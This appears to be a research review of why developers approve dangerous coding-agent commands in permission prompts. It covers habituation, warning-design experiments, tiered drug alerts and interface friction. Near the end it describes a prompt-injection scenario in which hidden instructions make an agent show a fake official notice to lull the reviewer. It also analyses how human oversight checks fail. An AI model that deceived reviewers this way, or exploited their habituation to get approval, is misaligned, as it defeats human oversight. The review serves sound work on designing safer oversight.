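Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so this doesn't show that spending longer on the code would have revealed more defects. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't deserve much effort, which makes the miss rate in this laboratory exercise a doubtful guide to production work.

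The programmers' misplaced confidence on the tasks with hidden defects barely fell after they saw the results of their first three solutions, from an average of 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect. Among the 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed another, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they caught the defect, and only one rated it as less thorough. People seem to notice when they have checked less than usual, even if they are unaware of what they missed.

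Skill in the programming language helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and people who often gave agents long tasks were no better at catching the defects than people who rarely did.

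## Habituation to the prompt and its spread to similar messages

A permission prompt can also lose its effect through repetition alone, whatever the reviewer believes about the commands inside it. This is habituation, which psychologists have found in animals as simple as worms. Someone who moves in beside a railway hears every train at first, but hardly notices them a few weeks later. Habituation can also spread to similar messages, so people who have dismissed a run of harmless ones may overlook a dangerous one that looks like them, even if they have never seen it before.

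### How people learn to ignore a stimulus

Habituation is a form of learning. In the early 1960s Evgeny Sokolov proposed that the brain stores a model of what it has sensed and compares each new stimulus with it (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021, *Context-Specific Habituation*). A mismatch draws the person's attention to the stimulus, and the closer the match, the more the brain suppresses that reaction. After a dozen permission prompts, a developer's brain has a good model of the dialog box's position, title and buttons. The command changes each time, but the developer may not look closely enough to notice.

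Allan Wagner offered a different explanation in the 1970s. He proposed that a stimulus can't fully activate its memory while that memory is still active, so prompts that come close together should lose their effect faster. He also predicted that people would link the stimulus to its surroundings and respond to it again in different ones. In one test, people learned to ignore a distracting shape that popped up over a background such as a country landscape. The next day, the shape distracted them again only if the background had changed, for example to an industrial landscape. A developer who ignores prompts in one program might therefore notice them in another. But few studies have tested this in humans, and two that measured changes in skin conductance found no effect of the surroundings.

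According to a newer theory, habituation occurs because nothing follows the stimulus, which would fit hundreds of approvals after which work continues as before. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, note that researchers agree on nine or ten regularities of habituation but not on their explanation. *Learning in Plants* lists faster habituation to weak stimuli and to frequent ones among these regularities. A small, plain prompt that appears every ten seconds is both weak and frequent.

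*Habituation to pain* notes that the standard definition of habituation, from 2009, excludes any decline caused by tired senses or muscles. Unlike fatigue, habituation is specific to the stimulus, so a developer who ignores permission prompts still notices a chat message. The response recovers when the stimulus is absent for a while, but rest helps a tired reviewer too, so an improvement after a break doesn't reveal which problem the reviewer had. Something new also brings a habituated response back at once, which shouldn't happen if the person is worn out. *The mechanism of dishabituation* adds that after a novel stimulus, people respond more strongly to the old one as well. A better test is therefore to show something new in the middle of a run and see whether attention returns.

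Habituation is also different from habit. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) place habituation at the start of a response, when attention weakens, and habit at the end, when the person acts. A developer who has clicked "allow" hundreds of times may notice the prompt and still click "allow" automatically. Fleck and Mitroff suspected something similar of people who pressed the "no target" key too soon.

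### What brain scans of security warnings show

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for habituation using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning, and fell further with later ones. If people respond to permission prompts the same way, they lose much of their attention long before the fiftieth prompt. Even some of Anthropic's testers who met the dangerous command early in a session may already have seen enough prompts to habituate.

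Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, followed the decline over more repetitions. They showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary pictures of software, six times each. Another 20 software pictures appeared only once, and the order of all the images was random. Activity in the brain's visual areas kept falling through all six viewings. Warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary pictures in a few regions, including one associated with fear, but the response there weakened just as much with repetition. Activity rose in regions associated with mind wandering. In almost every region, the pictures that appeared only once drew a stronger response than the last viewing of the repeated images, so general fatigue doesn't explain the decline.

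A night's rest only partly restores attention. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. People paid more attention to the warnings each morning than at the end of the previous session, but their attention still declined over the week. Judging by figures in the fuller report of the experiment, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, each night restored roughly a third of the looking time lost over a day's four viewings. This recovery shrank over the week in the eye-tracking data, but not in the brain scans.

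A weaker brain response to a warning doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision. Kirwan and colleagues told participants beforehand that the warnings were mock-ups and asked only whether each image was common in their experience, so participants had nothing to protect. The response may also weaken because familiar things take less effort to recognise, and someone who recognises a warning quickly could still obey it. Vance and colleagues argue that habituation is automatic and that users aren't being wilfully careless. The scans can't show that, because someone who had consciously decided that a warning didn't matter would probably also respond to it less.

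The repeated images in Kirwan and colleagues' experiment were identical, whereas a permission prompt contains a new command each time. People often seem to overlook new text in a familiar message, even though a reviewer could in principle stop noticing the box and still read the command. In a pop-up experiment, only 14% of users noticed at once that the text of a repeated message had changed.

Neuroscientists also disagree about why the response weakens. Nerve cells may need time to recover after firing, or the brain may predict what is coming and respond less to what it expects. Recent evidence supports a mixture of the two. If prediction plays a part, habituation to the box overlaps with the expectation of safety that builds over a long series of harmless commands, and researchers will find it hard to separate the two effects completely.

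### Ignoring a warning on first sight

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, measured what people did as well as how closely they looked. They recruited 600 people in the United States to spend about five minutes online sorting pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Participants had ten seconds for each picture and believed mistakes would reduce their bonus. They also believed the pictures came from live websites, so a security warning might be real.

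After each picture, a small box reported the participant's score, and they had to click "continue" before going on. Vance and colleagues modelled this box on the Firefox browser's request to share a user's location. Each participant saw a different message in place of one score box, and then the task ended. About half saw this message after the first picture, before any score box had appeared. The others saw it after the fifteenth picture, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

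The software chose the message at random from five. The request to share the user's location looked most like the score box, and the request to install a browser extension was the next most similar. Two others looked quite different. One offered to save a program file, and the other offered to open a spreadsheet with macros, small programs that attackers often use to spread malicious software. The fifth, a picture of a yellow duck, was the control for fatigue. If people were simply tired by the fifteenth picture, their response to the duck should have changed too.

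| Message | Accepted: shown first | Accepted: after 14 score boxes | Response time: shown first | Response time: after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | 25% | 46% | 4.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Install extension | 25% | 39% | 4.9 s | 4.2 s |
| Save program file | 3% | 3% | 4.5 s | 4.0 s |
| Open spreadsheet with macros | 13% | 8% | 3.9 s | 3.9 s |
| Picture of a duck | – | – | 4.2 s | 4.0 s |

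The percentages are calculated from the odds that Vance and colleagues report. After 14 score boxes, people were much more likely to accept the location request and somewhat more likely to accept the extension, but no more likely to accept either of the messages that looked different. The increase for the extension is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a decrease. Judging from the published odds, if similarity made no difference, a gap this large between the similar and dissimilar messages would occur about one time in 25.

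The messages also differed in what they asked for. A website might well have a reason to request someone's location, but an offer to save a program during a picture-sorting task is suspicious however it looks. People in a hurry might allow the first and still refuse the second. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that some of the messages did not suit the task.

The response times partly support them. After the score boxes, people answered the location request 1.1 seconds sooner but the duck only 0.2 seconds sooner, which could be chance, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Haste is harder to rule out, because a duck is odd enough to make even a hurried person stop and look. People also answered the program-file message half a second sooner. Vance and colleagues treat that as no change, although chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 50.

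Mouse movements fit the similarity explanation less well. People moved the mouse over the warnings faster after the score boxes, which Vance and colleagues interpret as a sign of reduced attention. But in their data, the increase in speed was about three times as large for the program-file message as for the location request. The experiment is good evidence that dismissing harmless messages changes how people treat a new one, but weaker evidence that the size of the change depends on how similar the messages are.

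People can therefore overlook a high-risk prompt the first time it appears. Nearly half of those who saw the location request after the score boxes accepted it, although it had not appeared earlier in the task. Reserving a warning for rare dangers won't prevent this if the warning looks like everything else on the screen. Software companies encourage that resemblance because consistent dialogs are easier to use. Reviewers also bring habits of attention from other programs. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day.

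In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command appeared in the same box as the safe ones, so it matched the earlier prompts more closely than any of these messages did. If a changed criterion caused the whole rise in accepted location requests, the criterion moved by about 0.6 standard deviations in a few minutes. The same calculation gives 0.7 for Anthropic's testers. Habituation could therefore be strong and quick enough to explain much of the testers' decline, though sharing a location is far less risky than running a destructive command.

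Vance and colleagues showed their messages much faster than people normally receive them, and they don't know whether the same number of messages spread over a day would have the same effect. But coding agents can produce prompts at least that fast. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* also reports that people became less likely to heed permission warnings over three weeks of ordinary phone use.

### Two large field studies

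Researchers had suspected this kind of spread for years. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent request, varying features such as the wording and button labels. Users accepted the request more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary reduced consent. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that licence agreements, which people usually have to accept to use a program, had trained users to accept anything similar.

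A lower consent rate could also mean that people declined because they realised they had a choice. Böhme and Köpsell therefore looked at how quickly people answered and whether they opened the online help, which are better signs of thought than consent.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how often ordinary users clicked through to the site after seeing a warning, using 25.4 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. They were testing a belief held by many security specialists at the time, that users ignore warnings whatever designers do.

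| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing trap | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings, so neglect is not inevitable, even among people who see dialogs all day. People may have learned which warnings deserved attention, since the malicious-software and phishing warnings were nearly always correct, whereas a connection warning often means only that a server is misconfigured.

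The design of the warnings can't explain all of the 37-point gap between the browsers on unverified connections. Firefox remembered the sites for which a user had made an exception, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one such site and visits another nine times. That person would click through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also completely blocked some important sites where people might have been most careful, which could account for up to 15 points. Firefox's warning looked sterner, with a picture of a policeman, and required three clicks where Chrome's required one. But Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much, because 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third.

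Repeated warnings may also have dulled Chrome users' attention. Users clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common kind, and 57% of those about an expired certificate, which were about a third as frequent. They also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt see this as consistent with warning fatigue, but they mention another explanation, that an expired certificate may surprise people because it often turns up on a site that used to work.

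People also took the warnings more seriously in ordinary use than in laboratories. In two earlier laboratory studies, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through older Firefox warnings about unverified connections, compared with 33% of users in ordinary use in 2013. The wording had changed by 2013, but 46% of the participants in one of the laboratory studies said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

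## Giving high-risk items a distinct appearance

If people overlook a dangerous prompt because it looks like the safe ones, a designer can make it look different. *The Fog of Warnings* gives some reason to hope this would work, because dismissing harmless boxes did not make people more willing to accept messages that looked different from those boxes. A distinct look could get reviewers to look at the prompt at all, and could signal that it is more dangerous than the others.

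### Why people notice a different look

People spot one red line on a page of grey text almost immediately, however long the page is, because they don't have to examine the lines one by one. Standing out like this is called salience, and it depends on the surroundings. On a page with lines in six colours, the red one is much harder to find.

A permission prompt usually appears without safe prompts beside it for comparison. Salience can make the prompt stand out from the rest of the screen, or make one dangerous path stand out from the rest of a long command. But whether the prompt seems different from earlier ones depends on the reviewer's memory of them, so novelty matters too. Vance and colleagues predicted that a warning that keeps changing would also leave a weaker memory, so that even the next version would seem fairly new.

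If every prompt has a red border, reviewers eventually learn to ignore it. Designers can avoid this by changing the look each time or by reserving one style for rare, dangerous items. Random changes may keep reviewers reading, but only a reserved style gives them a reason to think a particular command is dangerous, provided the software usually applies it to the right commands.

### Choosing the features

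Researchers used an earlier set of brain scans to compare twelve ways of altering a security warning. The four that held attention best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle as it appeared, and making it grow. The researchers scanned only a few people, in a single session, so some of the four may have ranked highest by chance.

**Colour** works quickly and can mark a single word or line. In work published in 1998, Benway studied why people searching web pages miss links that designers have tried to emphasise. Her thesis, *Banner blindness*, reports that a brightly coloured background on one item in a list of search results made people choose that item more often and more quickly. Red is an awkward choice for coding agents, though, because many developer tools already show deleted lines in red and added lines in green. About one man in twelve also has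 trouble telling those two colours apart.

A **symbol**, such as an exclamation mark in a triangle, or a **signal word** avoids that problem and still works on a screen without colour. American safety signs use "danger", "warning" and "caution" for decreasing degrees of hazard, but a developer can't learn from these words what the command will do. A description such as "Deletes branches on the shared server" would make that clear. People also don't necessarily respond to a more alarming message. In a 2007 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, most participants in an online-banking task carried on despite increasingly alarming security warnings.

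The evidence on **size** is mixed. The growing warning did well in the brain scans, but when Benway set one search result in very large text, people were slightly more likely to overlook it. Slightly larger text made no difference. The evidence on **motion** is also mixed. Jiggling helped in the scans, but animated banners did no better than still ones in Benway's experiments. A moving warning is also harder to read.

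**Sound**, unlike a visual feature, can reach a developer who is looking at another window. The twelve variations were all visual, so the scans provide no evidence about sound.

Position can matter as much as style. Benway's participants missed banners more often when the banners were high on the page, far from the links they were searching. A flag on a permission prompt should therefore probably go beside the command or the buttons. Moving the buttons may also help. In another 2007 experiment, people ignored risky messages less often when the software placed the buttons in random positions. The random placement may have interrupted a habitual click, even in people who still weren't paying much attention to the message.

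A different layout can make the danger easier to understand. Hossain and colleagues tested a screen with the same facts as their prompt with a log of earlier steps, but in a different arrangement. It quoted the user's restriction at the top, highlighted the relevant steps, and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. For example, it showed that an attachment had been built from raw invoice rows, when the user had allowed the agent to send only totals.

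Volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe actions with this screen, compared with 32.5% with the log. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer approvals to 3.8 points more, so there may be no real benefit. Decisions were no slower with the rearranged screen, taking a median of 33 seconds compared with 39. Unlike a red border, the screen also gave volunteers part of the reasoning they would otherwise have had to do themselves. Hossain and colleagues point out that highlighting a forbidden recipient is enough when the recipient is the problem, but not when the danger comes from what the agent did several steps earlier.

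### Three weeks of changing warnings

The longer of the two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* tested warnings whose appearance changed, on people's own phones. Vance and colleagues recruited 134 students, who thought they were helping to study how people rank apps. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to install three of ten apps from an Android app store and rank them. The researchers had built the store, but they told the students it belonged to someone else and that some of its apps might be unsafe.

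Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to refuse any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting, and they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

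The software randomly assigned each student to a fixed or a changing warning. Only the list of permissions varied in the fixed warning. The changing warning had 16 designs, half of them animated. Students assigned to it saw a random mix of four designs, with a new set every four days.

The analysis covers the 102 students who took part on at least seven of the 15 days, 55 with the fixed warning and 47 with the changing one. They saw 7,248 warnings, of which 2,695 listed a forbidden permission. Both groups at first rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students with the fixed warning rejected 55% and those with the changing warning 76%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100.

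Vance and colleagues' statistical model shows how the loss builds up. It predicts the natural logarithm of the odds that a student rejects a risky app. For the fixed warning, leaving aside the effect of rest, this is

2.082 − 0.027 × number of warnings seen

At the start, the odds are about 8 to 1, which is a rejection rate of 89%. The students saw an average of 71 warnings each (7,248 / 102), and

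2.082 − 0.027 × 71 = 0.165

The odds of rejection are then e^0.165, or about 1.18 to 1, so the rejection rate is 1.18 / 2.18, or about 54%. The observed rate is close, at 55%.

For the changing warning, the model subtracts only 0.012 for each warning seen. The starting value is slightly higher, at 2.320, although that difference could easily be due to chance. After 71 warnings, the model predicts a rejection rate of 81%, or 77% if the changing warning starts from the same value as the fixed one.

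Changing the warning's appearance therefore slowed the decline by more than half but didn't stop it. If the formula held beyond the experiment, the changing warning would fall to 54% after about 180 warnings. The students saw fewer than five a day, so reaching that point would have taken them more than seven weeks. A developer with a busy coding agent could see 180 prompts in a day or two.

In the model, students were also more likely to reject a risky warning after a break of at least a day, enough to raise a 54% rejection rate to about 70%. This estimate is imprecise, since it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The benefit was about the same for both kinds of warning.

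More than a third of the warnings were risky, so the students had little reason to assume that any given one was safe, and their decline probably wasn't a prevalence effect. However, nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that they may have stopped believing in the danger. Neither group suffered any consequences, so this doesn't easily explain why one declined more slowly.

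The analysis included only the risky warnings, so the published figures can't rule out that the changing designs made students nervous and led them to refuse more safe apps as well. The 32 students who dropped out of the study may also have skewed the results, because those who found the changing designs irritating may have been more likely to leave.

The main difficulty in applying the result to permission prompts is that both safe and risky warnings changed in appearance. A student who saw a new colour or animation still had to read the list to find out whether the app was dangerous. The experiment is therefore good evidence that novelty keeps people reading, but it did not test a style reserved for high-risk items. Such a style might work better because it identifies the dangerous item, or worse because people see the same style each time.

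Eye tracking in the paper's other experiment was less favorable to the changing designs. Each time the 15 participants saw a warning again, they looked at fewer points on it, and this decline was about a third slower when the design changed. But they looked at fewer points on the changing warnings than on the unchanging ones to begin with, partly because some of the changing warnings moved. Judging by the published coefficients, this was still true at the fourth viewing of the day.

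### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospitals have tried something closer to a style reserved for high-risk items. When a doctor orders a drug that interacts badly with another the patient is taking, the ordering software shows an alert. Some hospitals sort these alerts into tiers by severity and treat each tier differently. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts at two academic hospitals over a year. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one used tiers.

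| Alerts that doctors accepted | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The software blocked the order, so the 100% is not evidence that anybody paid more attention. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes the tiers in outpatient clinics of the same hospital group. For the most severe interactions, the button to continue stayed inactive until the doctor agreed to stop the other drug. For the middle tier, the doctor could continue after giving a reason. The lowest tier was a line of text on the ordering screen that doctors didn't have to respond to.

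The moderately severe alerts are more informative, because doctors could override them at both hospitals and still accepted nearly three times as many at the one with tiers. But the tiers changed how often alerts interrupted doctors as well as how the alerts looked. A presentation slide about these results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that fewer interruptions reduced alert fatigue. The hospitals also had different doctors and patients.

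Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later made the opposite change. In 2015 it replaced its in-house record system, which had clearly distinct alert tiers, with a commercial one that interrupted doctors for every tier and let them override any alert. In the new system, only colour, an icon and a label distinguished the tiers. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the six months before and after the switch.

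| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting alerts per 100 orders | About 2 | About 11 |
| Top tier accepted | 100%, because the system blocked the order | 8.4% |
| Middle tier accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% |

Under the new system, doctors accepted the most severe alerts hardly more often than the middle ones, despite the different colour, icon and label. At the untiered hospital in the earlier comparison, doctors had accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones. This comparison is rough because the lists of drug pairs differed, but it provides no evidence that the marks helped.

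Part of the fall in acceptance could be sensible, since the new system warned about many more interactions, including minor ones. But that can't explain all of it, because doctors accepted only 28 of 173 alerts (16%) for five drug pairs that the old system had blocked outright and the new one also placed in its top tier.

The new system also showed alerts later, when the doctor had done most of the work and was about to sign the order. It often showed several at once, and one click could dismiss them all. Nine months after the switch, the hospital hid the lowest tier of alerts, which halved the number of interruptions. Acceptance of top-tier alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, so the number of alerts seems to explain little of the earlier fall in acceptance.

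Wright and colleagues think that the loss of strong tiers was a major cause. They rely partly on results from Paterno and colleagues, which they describe as a before-and-after comparison of one system that introduced tiers, although the original paper compared two hospitals. With strong tiers, alerts at each level looked different, but top-level alerts also blocked the order and bottom-level alerts did not interrupt. The drug studies are better evidence for blocking orders and avoiding interruptions than for colours and icons.

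### Tests with AI agents

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of giving AI agents' high-risk prompts a distinct appearance. In Anthropic's experiment, every tester saw the dangerous command in the familiar box. Yan varied which actions produced a prompt but described them in the same words to everyone. Hossain and colleagues varied what information was shown and how it was arranged. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compares a new kind of consent prompt with an ordinary one and reports how 16 people rated them.

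Anthropic's method would suit a direct test of whether a distinct appearance helps reviewers catch dangerous commands. Some testers could see the dangerous command in the usual box and others could see it in a new style. A third group could see the new style on a harmless command, to measure how many false alarms it causes. Testing whether the effect lasts would also require people who had already seen the style many times.

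Companies mostly distinguish high-risk actions by what the user has to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), other agents add information, either an explanation of why a command is risky or a summary that the user can expand. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability and transparency.

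A related experiment with chatbots suggests that visible warnings have a limited effect. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested on-screen notes about problems such as overconfident answers. People rated many of the notes helpful, including 80% of those about overconfidence, and said they checked important or doubtful claims more often. But in most conversations they did not explicitly respond to the note, and direct scrutiny of the answers did not increase significantly. The notes may have had more effect than the logs show, since people can check a claim without the log recording it.

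### When people overlook the emphasis

People can overlook a prominent box because they have learned that such boxes rarely contain what they need. Benway called this banner blindness. Her participants often missed the link they were looking for when it was in a distinctive banner. They also missed plain-text banners that looked nothing like advertisements, so resemblance to advertising can't fully explain this. They seemed to concentrate on the parts of the page with many links and ignore the rest. This would also explain why a coloured background helped, since the coloured item was inside the list they were already reading.

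On a permission prompt, the equivalent would be to colour the dangerous part of the command and leave out the large banner above it. An unusual layout is a riskier way to get attention. Owens, Palmer and Chaparro (2014), who studied how people overlook text advertisements, warn that breaking page layout conventions may make people overlook the advertisements even more and make the site harder to use.

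Other software can also imitate a warning style. Fake virus alerts on websites copy the look of real ones, and people who have seen several fakes may distrust a real alert. An agent adds another risk because its messages often appear in the same window as the permission prompt. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a file the agent reads, the agent might print a fake official notice to reassure the reviewer just before asking for approval. The software around the agent should therefore draw the flag, in a part of the screen where the agent can't write. Hossain and colleagues apply the same principle to the content of their approval screen, which comes from a separate record of the agent's actions and never from the agent's own account.

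Even genuine warnings become less effective when they are common. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital had classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. They may often have been right, since pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners. By contrast, in the clinics Paterno described, only 73 of 16,603 alerts in a year (0.4%) were in the top tier.

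A reserved style has to be rare to stay effective. In Vance and colleagues' experiment, fewer than five fixed warnings a day were enough to lower students' rejections from 87% to 55% in three weeks. A reserved style that never changes is a similar fixed warning, and a developer who answers 200 prompts a day would see it roughly as often if the software flagged one prompt in 42. Flags might lose their effect more slowly than the students' warnings if most of them turned out to be justified. Varying the style might also help, but developers would then find it harder to learn that it signals danger.

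## Making the reviewer read before approving

A reviewer can click "allow" without looking at a red border. An interface can make that harder with a required action, which keeps the "allow" button inactive until the reviewer has waited, moved the mouse over the command or typed part of it. Adding a step doesn't guarantee that people will think more, since most people who had clicked twice to get past Firefox's old connection warning went on to click a third time. The useful actions seem to be those that involve the text the reviewer needs to read.

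### Delaying, revealing, swiping and retyping

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several required actions on 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games. The researchers secretly ran one of the game sites, which showed an imitation Windows dialog offering to install a plug-in. The dialog listed the publisher as Microsoft for some participants and as "Miicr0s0ft", with an extra i and two zeros, for others.

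Each required action started when the participant moved the mouse over the option to install. Refusing never took any extra effort.

- **Delay:** a yellow highlight spread from the install option to the publisher's name, and the option stayed inactive for five seconds.
- **Reveal:** the publisher's name vanished and reappeared letter by letter over four seconds.
- **Swipe:** the participant had to move the mouse across the name from left to right.
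- **Retype:** the participant had to type the name, with pasting disabled.

Two other versions drew attention to the name without tying an action to it. One showed it in yellow on black, as on some safety signs. The other opened a small extra pop-up that asked the participant to check the publisher and click "OK". The d' values in the table are calculated from the published counts, with a refusal of the fake publisher treated as a hit.

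| Dialog | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from Microsoft | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 63% | 0.1 |
| Extra pop-up | 55% | 68% | 0.4 |
| Yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 0.6 |
| Delay | 31% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Reveal | 30% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Swipe | 36% | 56% | 0.5 |
| Retype | 32% | 60% | 0.7 |

With the plain dialog, people installed the fake almost as readily as the real one. Delay, reveal, swiping and retyping cut installations of the fake roughly in half, although swiping was significantly better than the plain dialog only with the moving highlight. The extra pop-up, where people could easily click "OK" to confirm that they had checked something without checking it, helped so little that its effect could easily be chance.

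Yellow text worked nearly as well as the required actions, and nobody had to wait for it. These participants had never seen the emphasis before, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on a reviewer who sees it every day.

### Safe requests that people gave up on

Required actions can also discourage people from approving harmless requests. In the plug-in experiment, 58% of people who faced a delay, reveal, swipe or retyping installed the genuine plug-in, compared with 63% of those who saw the plain dialog, though that difference could be due to chance.

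The drawback was much clearer in a second experiment, where a game requested extra permission either to store a cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer.

| Dialog | Allowed access to all files | Allowed a cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51% | 57% |
| Five-second delay | 27% | 36% |
| Ten-second delay | 19% | 24% |
| Highlight and swipe | 30% | 49% |
| Retype | 7% | 23% |

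The ten-second delay made people much more likely to turn down the dangerous request, but they turned down the cookie request almost as often. Their d' was about 0.2, the same as with the plain dialog, so they were no better at telling the two requests apart. The wait had only made them more willing to give up. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that the additional five seconds were not worth adding.

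People who had to retype distinguished the dangerous request from the harmless one better, with a d' of about 0.7, but only 28 people in that group saw the dangerous request and 30 saw the harmless one. The other groups with a required action were nearly as small.

These participants could give up easily because they lost only a few minutes of a game. A developer halfway through a repair needs the command to run, so the same ten-second wait might lead to few extra refusals, and the developer might spend much of it looking at another window.

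### Noticing a change after many identical pop-ups

A third experiment tested the same ideas on people who had seen the dialog many times. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid 872 people to answer as many pop-ups as they could in five minutes. At first only the "yes" button worked, and a status line showed how many pop-ups the person had dismissed. After 150 seconds, or after 22 pop-ups in two of the groups, the status line changed to an instruction to press "no" if they wanted to finish early, which they could do on full pay. The researchers counted how many people pressed "no" the first time this message appeared.

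| Pop-up | Pressed "no" the first time | Median pop-ups before the change | Median seconds per pop-up by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14% | 54 | 1.1 |
| Plain, shorter run | 13% | 22 | 1.1 |
| Yellow on black | 15% | 50 | 1.0 |
| Yellow on black, shorter run | 19% | 22 | 1.1 |
| Delay | 59% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Highlight and reveal | 56% | 15 | 7.4 |
| Highlight and swipe | 43% | 18 | 4.5 |
| Swipe | 58% | 17 | 5.1 |
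| Retype | 73% | 6 | 15.9 |

The yellow text had worked well on people who were new to it, but now it made almost no difference. It had appeared on every pop-up, including dozens with nothing worth reading, so people had good reason to ignore it. The result therefore isn't evidence against a distinct style that the software reserves for rare, dangerous items. The required actions still helped, even though they had also appeared on every pop-up.

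The experiment probably overstates their benefit somewhat. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues acknowledge that someone tired of retyping a line has more reason to look for a way out than someone clicking once a second. People who retyped had also seen only about six pop-ups when the message changed, so they had less chance to habituate.

The delay group also doesn't show what waiting does by itself, because a moving highlight led people's eyes to the status line during the wait. With a bare countdown, they might have checked their email instead. The group that saw the text revealed letter by letter waited about as long and did about as well, so the reveal added nothing to the highlight and the wait. Adding the highlight to the swipe seems to have made the results worse. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suspect that the highlight and the swiping arrow made the text harder to read.

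People got faster with practice. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds because most people had to learn how to do it, but later swipes took about 5 seconds. Retyping time fell from 58 seconds to 16 and stayed there.

Suppose that the same shares applied to permission prompts, which is optimistic, and that one prompt in 200 was dangerous. Swiping would add about 4 seconds to every prompt, or 14 minutes for each dangerous command. Reviewers would catch 58% of these commands, compared with 14% with a plain prompt, so each additional catch would take about 31 minutes of swiping. With retyping, it would take about 84 minutes. Either is worth the time if it avoids rebuilding a database. But a developer with 200 prompts a day would spend 49 extra minutes retyping and would probably switch the prompts off before seeing the benefit, so required actions are practical only if few prompts have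 them.

### Does swiping prevent habituation?

Everyone in the pop-up experiment had seen several pop-ups before the message changed. Bravo-Lillo (2014) points out in *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* that the experiment therefore could not show whether required actions prevented habituation or simply helped people at every stage. A follow-up experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) changed the message after 1, 3 or 20 pop-ups, or after 150 seconds.

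With the plain pop-up, the share of people who responded to the new message fell threefold as the run grew longer. It also fell with some of the required actions, but not with swiping or retyping, the two that made people do something with the text.

In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with the original software and reprinted the 2014 counts for the plain and swipe versions. Each percentage below comes from about 100 people.

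| Pop-up | After 1 | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2014 | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Swipe, 2014 | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Plain, 2019 | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, 2019 | 55% | 44% | 37% |

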